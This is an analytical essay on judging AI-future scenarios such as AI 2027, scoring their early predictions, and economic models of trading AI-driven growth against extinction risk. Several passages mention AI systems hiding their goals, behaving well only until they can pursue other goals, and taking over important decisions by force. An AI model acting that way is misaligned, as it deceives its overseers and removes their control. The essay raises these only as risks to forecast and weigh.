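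The group found a gap in its own plan by writing it out as a story. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI became a superhuman programmer, but much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. The group added a crash programme to develop that technology, which also changed what it wanted governments to do now.

Passing the test is not enough to justify adopting a plan. The group compares the test to asking a building firm for blueprints, which helps rule out bad bids but doesn't mean the firm should get the contract. Writers can also miss difficulties in their own plans. Plan A's writers had already scrutinized it when Forethought pointed out that neither superpower might want to carry out the threat on which the deal depends. Tests by a policy's critics are probably more valuable, but AI Futures Project observes that writing a careful scenario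 about a rival's proposal takes a lot of work and does little to help win the argument.

One reader objected that real leaders often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be less realistic. The group allows for irrational behaviour but wants the writer to explain it. That seems fair, because a proposal's supporters might otherwise assume only the mistakes that help their proposal. The group also recommends writing several stories, since a policy that works in one can fail in others.

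### Why a detailed story feels too likely

The earlier estimate for the race ending of *AI 2027* multiplied the probabilities of seven steps, each 80% likely given the ones before. With ten such steps, the chance of all of them happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet a reader who finds each step believable may think the whole story will probably happen.

Psychologists call one cause of this error the simulation heuristic, the habit of judging events as more likely when they are easy to imagine. Adding detail makes a story easier to imagine but can only lower its probability. Stories also hide which steps are doubtful, because a narrator has to pick one outcome where a forecaster could give it a probability, such as 38%.

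As with the race ending, other events can replace a step that fails. If there is an even chance of this each time, each stage has a 90% chance of leading to the next, and the chance of reaching the outcome rises to about 35%. The higher figure is justified only if the substitutes are real, and a writer attached to an ending may find it too easy to think of them.

A scenario can also be useful even when its outcome is unlikely. For example, the missing verification technology would be a problem for almost any agreement between rivals, whenever they signed it. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to American war games about Taiwan, which help officers notice questions they had not considered.

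*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, an early check of the scenario's first steps, similarly argues that the scenario was mainly meant to play out an example of an intelligence explosion, not to give accurate dates. That defence is only partly convincing, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge their scenario on how accurate it is.

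### Three checks before the future arrives

The easiest check is for internal consistency, which often needs only arithmetic. For example, Plan A's dividend doesn't match its economic growth. A scenario that fails this check needs repair, but passing doesn't rule out that it is false.

A second check is to change one premise and see how much the result changes. In the three-input model above, raising the required speedup from 20 to 32 times delays the milestone by only three or four months. But if AI currently makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower bound, the wait grows from 21 months to about 44. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the current speedup, which nobody has measured well.

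One bad estimate can spoil a forecast even when its other estimates are good, as happened with Ajeya Cotra's older model of AI timelines. A reader discussing *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong quotes Scott Alexander's review of the model. According to the review, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year when the true figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

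A third check is to look at early indicators, which are measurements that should differ between scenarios well before the outcomes do. If an event has a 90% chance under a fast scenario and a 30% chance under a slow one, seeing it triples the odds in favour of the fast scenario. If it has a 90% chance under both, seeing it favours neither. This is why unemployment in 2026 could not distinguish between Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios.

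*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists several values for the end of 2026 that would fit *AI 2027*. AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion and be worth $2.5 trillion. The research speedup is the hardest to measure but probably the most informative, since revenue could also grow quickly if AI were a very successful ordinary technology.

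Indicators work best when people fix the thresholds in advance. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because of new measurements from METR, but also because a new model had impressed him, and he lowered the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, lowering that requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

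*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

### How AI 2027 has scored

A scenario's predictions can be scored only after their dates have passed. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast progress had been relative to the predicted pace. It then averaged these estimates across categories such as revenue and computing power, and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

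| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group judged that most of the story's descriptions were on pace. For example, it had expected that agents for everyday tasks would have trouble attracting users, while coding agents would begin to change how programmers worked.

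The 65% depends on how the predictions were averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the group did not want these to dominate. If every prediction had counted equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The group chose the lowest of these figures, which is slight evidence that it was not trying to flatter itself.

The group graded itself, which is less reassuring. It chose the categories, judged the descriptions and had to estimate some of the outcomes. The speedup from AI scored badly mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In replies to readers, the group said that the speedup had clearly grown during 2025, so the grade was arguably too harsh. An outside grader might agree, but would have less of a stake in a better grade.

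Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 also overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the survey, though the AI Futures Project helped write that analysis too. OpenAI has since said that the test had flawed tasks and that models had seen some of the tasks in training, so a low score was weaker evidence of slow progress than it seemed.

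In August, the group raised its estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase may be because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* no longer counted the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow one in the table. The update also reports clear misses. In the story, China's government had united its AI companies in a national effort by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. Its largest error was on a survey of how much the public cared about AI.

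By November, the group thought that one part of the story was ahead of schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as the story predicted for five months later. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. In August, this speedup had been among the slowest of the story's measures, so the change probably reflects better information as much as faster progress. The estimate also rests on one company's data.

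### What an early score says about 2050

Even a large error in the predicted pace of AI progress makes little difference over 25 years. *AI 2027* places the transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Anyone who otherwise accepted the scenario would still expect superintelligence two decades before 2050.

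Early success also leaves most of a scenario untested. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance, the first two coming true raises the probability of the whole scenario only from 11% to about 17%. The steps that came true first were mostly about coding, money and computing power. Later steps depend on whether AI systems hide their goals and how governments respond, and someone who predicted the early steps well may not predict these as well. In his previous scenario, from 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. This is good evidence that he can forecast AI a few years ahead, but nobody has a comparable record over 25 years.

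Predictions about alignment are especially hard to score. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. A well-behaved system in 2026 is consistent with scenarios in which alignment works and with scenarios in which the system behaves well only until it can act on other goals.

The two endings of *AI 2027*, one in which humans keep control and one in which almost everyone dies, share every event up to the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. If all the scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 came true, they would therefore support both endings equally. The first event that could distinguish the endings is a leading developer's decision on whether to keep using a powerful system after a serious but unproven warning.

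## How can good and catastrophic outcomes be weighed against each other?

A developer that keeps using a powerful system after an unproven warning accepts some chance of catastrophe in return for faster progress. Whether that is a good bet depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the progress is worth.

GDP is a poor measure for weighing good outcomes against catastrophic ones. Suppose one policy is certain to make the economy ten times as large, while another has an even chance of making it 100 times as large or killing everyone. Expected GDP under the second policy is at least 50 times today's level, so someone maximizing expected GDP would choose the gamble. GDP per person doesn't solve the problem, because it is undefined when there are no people. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plot human extinction as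 one of five paths for world GDP per person up to 2050. Such a line can show production ending, but not how much growth people should give up to avoid extinction.

Economists compare expected welfare. They give each outcome a number for how well people's lives go, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results. Death usually counts as zero, and extra consumption adds less welfare the richer people already are.

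### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines that AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year people use it. He chose the 1% for illustration. If people use AI for T years, humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T), and survivors permanently consume e^(0.1T) times as much as today.

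To compare the two, Jones needs a value for being alive. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, which is roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If today's consumption is 1, welfare u at consumption c is then

- u = 6 + ln c, for γ = 1
- u = 7 − 1/c, for γ = 2
- u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²), for γ = 3

γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. All three formulas give welfare of 6 today. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, so welfare can rise without limit. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the second only 0.25, and welfare can never exceed 7, however much consumption grows.

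Each additional year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of death. This is worthwhile until people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. With γ = 1, they reach that point when they are 55 times as rich as today, so they would use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction in total. With γ = 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, and accept a 4% chance.

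The answer is just as sensitive to the size of the risk. If AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, people should stop using it once a year of life was worth five times a year's consumption. A year of life is already worth six times that, so they should never start using it, even with γ = 1.

### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which everybody either dies immediately or enjoys the benefits of AI from then on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the largest risk of death worth taking.

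| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises welfare from 6 to 7. That would justify a 1 in 7 risk if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level forever. But people would get richer without AI too, which halves the acceptable risk.

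Longer lives do not lose value in the same way. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds the annual death rate, which is also 1%. If AI halves the death rate, the combined rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and a constant stream of welfare becomes a third more valuable, which alone would justify a 25% risk.

The result assumes that people can get the new medicines only by taking the gamble. If narrower AI tools could find most of the cures, the acceptable risk would fall towards the lower figures. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to the model, and his 2025 correction shows that pausing is sometimes the best choice.

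### Why one estimate tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, sort scenarios by four questions:

1. Does AI arrive that can do every job better than people?
2. If so, does it take over the important decisions, by force or because people let it?
3. If it does, are its goals misaligned from the start?
4. If they are not, do they go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct?

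If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of answering yes, the chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Assigning even odds to every question gives 19%. The later failures include side effects that build up as the economy grows, and an AI that stops working after people have come to depend on it.

Growiec and Prettner assume that output grows by 30% a year if AI makes the decisions and by 1.75% if it doesn't, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. This may exaggerate the trade-off between growth and human control. In Plan A, the economy grows even faster while people are still in charge.

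With γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, they find that an immediate risk of extinction is acceptable only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come eventually, it would be acceptable only if it were at least 196 years away. The limit on immediate risk would be 45% with γ = 1 and about 0.001% with γ = 2.

Jones's limit with γ = 2 is 4.9%, thousands of times higher. Most of the gap comes from how much a year of life is worth in each model. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that today's level is about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or $17 million for an average American. If a year of life were worth six times a year's consumption, as Jones assumes, their 0.28% limit would rise to about 16%.

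The size of the limit determines whether disputes about probability affect the decision. With a limit of 0.28%, even the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, should refuse the gamble. With a limit of 16%, they should accept it, but Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the chance of doom at about 50%, should still refuse.

The case for spending on safety is more robust. Using γ = 1, Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%. These figures are high largely because they assume 30% growth forever. But even if consumption never grew, removing a 1% risk would be worth nearly 6% of consumption a year.

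Nobody knows how much such a sum would reduce the risk. Still, Growiec and Prettner put current spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of world output, so a large increase could be worthwhile even if much of the money achieved nothing.

### Counting only people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about longer lives much further. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if

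(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever the risk is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares the launch to heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. The table shows the best time to launch if the initial risk is 50%.

| What people value | If safety never improves | If the risk falls by 10% a year |
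|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | Now | After 9.4 years |
| Later years less (3% discount) | Never | After 11.3 years |
| As above, but life afterwards is twice as good | Now | After 6.7 years |

With the discount, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth about 33. A 50% chance of 33 is worth less than 18, so waiting forever is better than launching. If the quality of life doubles after the launch, launching is better.

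Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system.

The comparison with surgery is weak because a patient consents to an operation on their own body, while a launch would risk everyone's life. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent under present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, Haggstrom, at 58, would gain more from an early launch than most people, so his objection is hardly about his own life expectancy.

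### Whose welfare counts, and who takes the risk?

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who are not yet born. Including them does not always favor caution. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. Someone who cares about humanity continuing, and not only about the total years lived, would reject that risk.

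Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, though he acknowledges that many would disagree. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that children can carry on a family after individual deaths but not after extinction. They also find that extinction risk makes people more impatient. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out each year, a benefit 50 years away would lose about 40% of its value, so long-term investments in safety would look less attractive. This effect is clearest for dangers that people cannot reduce. When spending could remove most of the danger, a larger risk also increases the gain from spending.

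Bostrom also sets aside the possibility that AI systems have welfare of their own. On Jones's scale with γ = 2, a one-off gamble to raise welfare from today's 6 to the maximum of 7 justifies a risk of about 14%. If a civilisation of contented AIs replaced humanity and its welfare counted as 3, the acceptable risk would rise to 25%. If the good outcome instead relied on AI workers whose suffering cancelled the gain of 1, no risk would be acceptable. There is no agreed way to put human and AI welfare on the same scale, so these figures show only that AI welfare could raise or lower the acceptable risk.

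Expected welfare also doesn't show who gains. Suppose everyone faces the same risk of death, but only 1% of people receive infinite consumption and everyone else's consumption stays the same. Average welfare rises from 6 to 6.01, and the acceptable risk falls from 14% to about 0.17%. If machines take over most work and a few people own them, a calculation that uses average consumption could justify far too much risk.

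Poorer people have more to gain from growth. In Jones's example with a 2% annual risk and γ = 2, an American with average consumption should refuse to use AI. Someone who consumes half as much should accept, because a year of their life is worth only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. These values reflect what people would pay, not whose life matters more. Bostrom finds similar conflicts between the old and the young, and between the sick and the healthy.

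The people who decide may not represent any of these groups. Growiec and Prettner expect a few politicians and chief executives to make the choice, and suspect these people are unusually willing to take existential risks. In *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, decision-makers who value only their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

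### The same facts, different rankings

Suppose racing to superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction. Slowing down delays superintelligence by ten years and cuts the risk to 5%. Halting avoids the risk but gives up the benefits. The first row of the table ranks these policies using Bostrom's life expectancies. The next three rows use Jones's model, with 10% growth after a successful launch.

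| What counts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today | Race | Slow | Halt |
| Consumption, γ = 1 | Slow | Race | Halt |
| Consumption, γ = 2 | Halt | Slow | Race |
| Consumption and half the death rate, γ = 2 | Slow | Race | Halt |
| Humanity's survival above everything else | Halt | Slow | Race |

Different probabilities would change the order again. If racing carried a 1% risk and slowing a 0.25% risk, racing would come first in the third row. In the last row, slowing would rank above halting if humanity otherwise faced a 10% risk of extinction from causes that safe AI could remove.

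So people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about what to do. Anyone who uses a calculation to argue for racing or halting should at least state whose lives it counts and what it assumes about γ, because changing either can reverse the result.

### Choosing a policy that is rarely terrible

When people can't agree on the probabilities, a government could look for a policy that does tolerably well in many scenarios, even if it is not the best in any of them. This is called robust decision-making. O'Neill and colleagues recommend a related idea, satisficing, which means aiming for an outcome that is good enough rather than the best possible.

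The next table uses Jones's model with γ = 2 and half the death rate, and sets the welfare from halting at 100. Each column heading gives the extinction risk from racing and then from slowing.

| Policy | AI is fairly safe (1%, 0.25%) | AI is dangerous (50%, 20%) | AI is nearly always fatal (95%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 140 | 70 | 7 |
| Slow | 132 | 110 | 40 |
| Halt | 100 | 100 | 100 |

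One common rule is to pick the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the government considers only the possibilities that AI is fairly safe or that it is dangerous, the rule favors slowing, which falls short by at most 8 points, while racing and halting could each fall short by 40. If the government also considers the possibility that AI is nearly always fatal, the rule favors halting, because slowing could then fall short by 60 points and halting by at most 40.

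The government never had to say how likely the fatal case was, but including that case still determined its decision. Leaving a case out treats it as impossible, but a very unlikely disaster that is included can influence the decision as much as a likely one. People using robust decision-making therefore settle part of the argument about probabilities when they choose the scenarios. The method is still useful for spotting policies that look good only if one forecast is right, as racing does here.

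A policy can also change as evidence comes in. If a government slowed down, discovered that AI was nearly always fatal and then halted, it would score 100 points instead of 40. Bostrom models a version of this in which developers repeatedly test a finished system, and each test fails with a probability equal to the system's true risk. A system with an 80% risk would pass five such tests only about 0.03% of the time, compared with 33% for a system with a 20% risk and 59% for one with a 10% risk. The tests would therefore catch a terrible system but could easily miss one with a 20% risk, which is far above most of the limits that Jones calculates for growth alone. They also wouldn't help if developers launched the system whatever the results.
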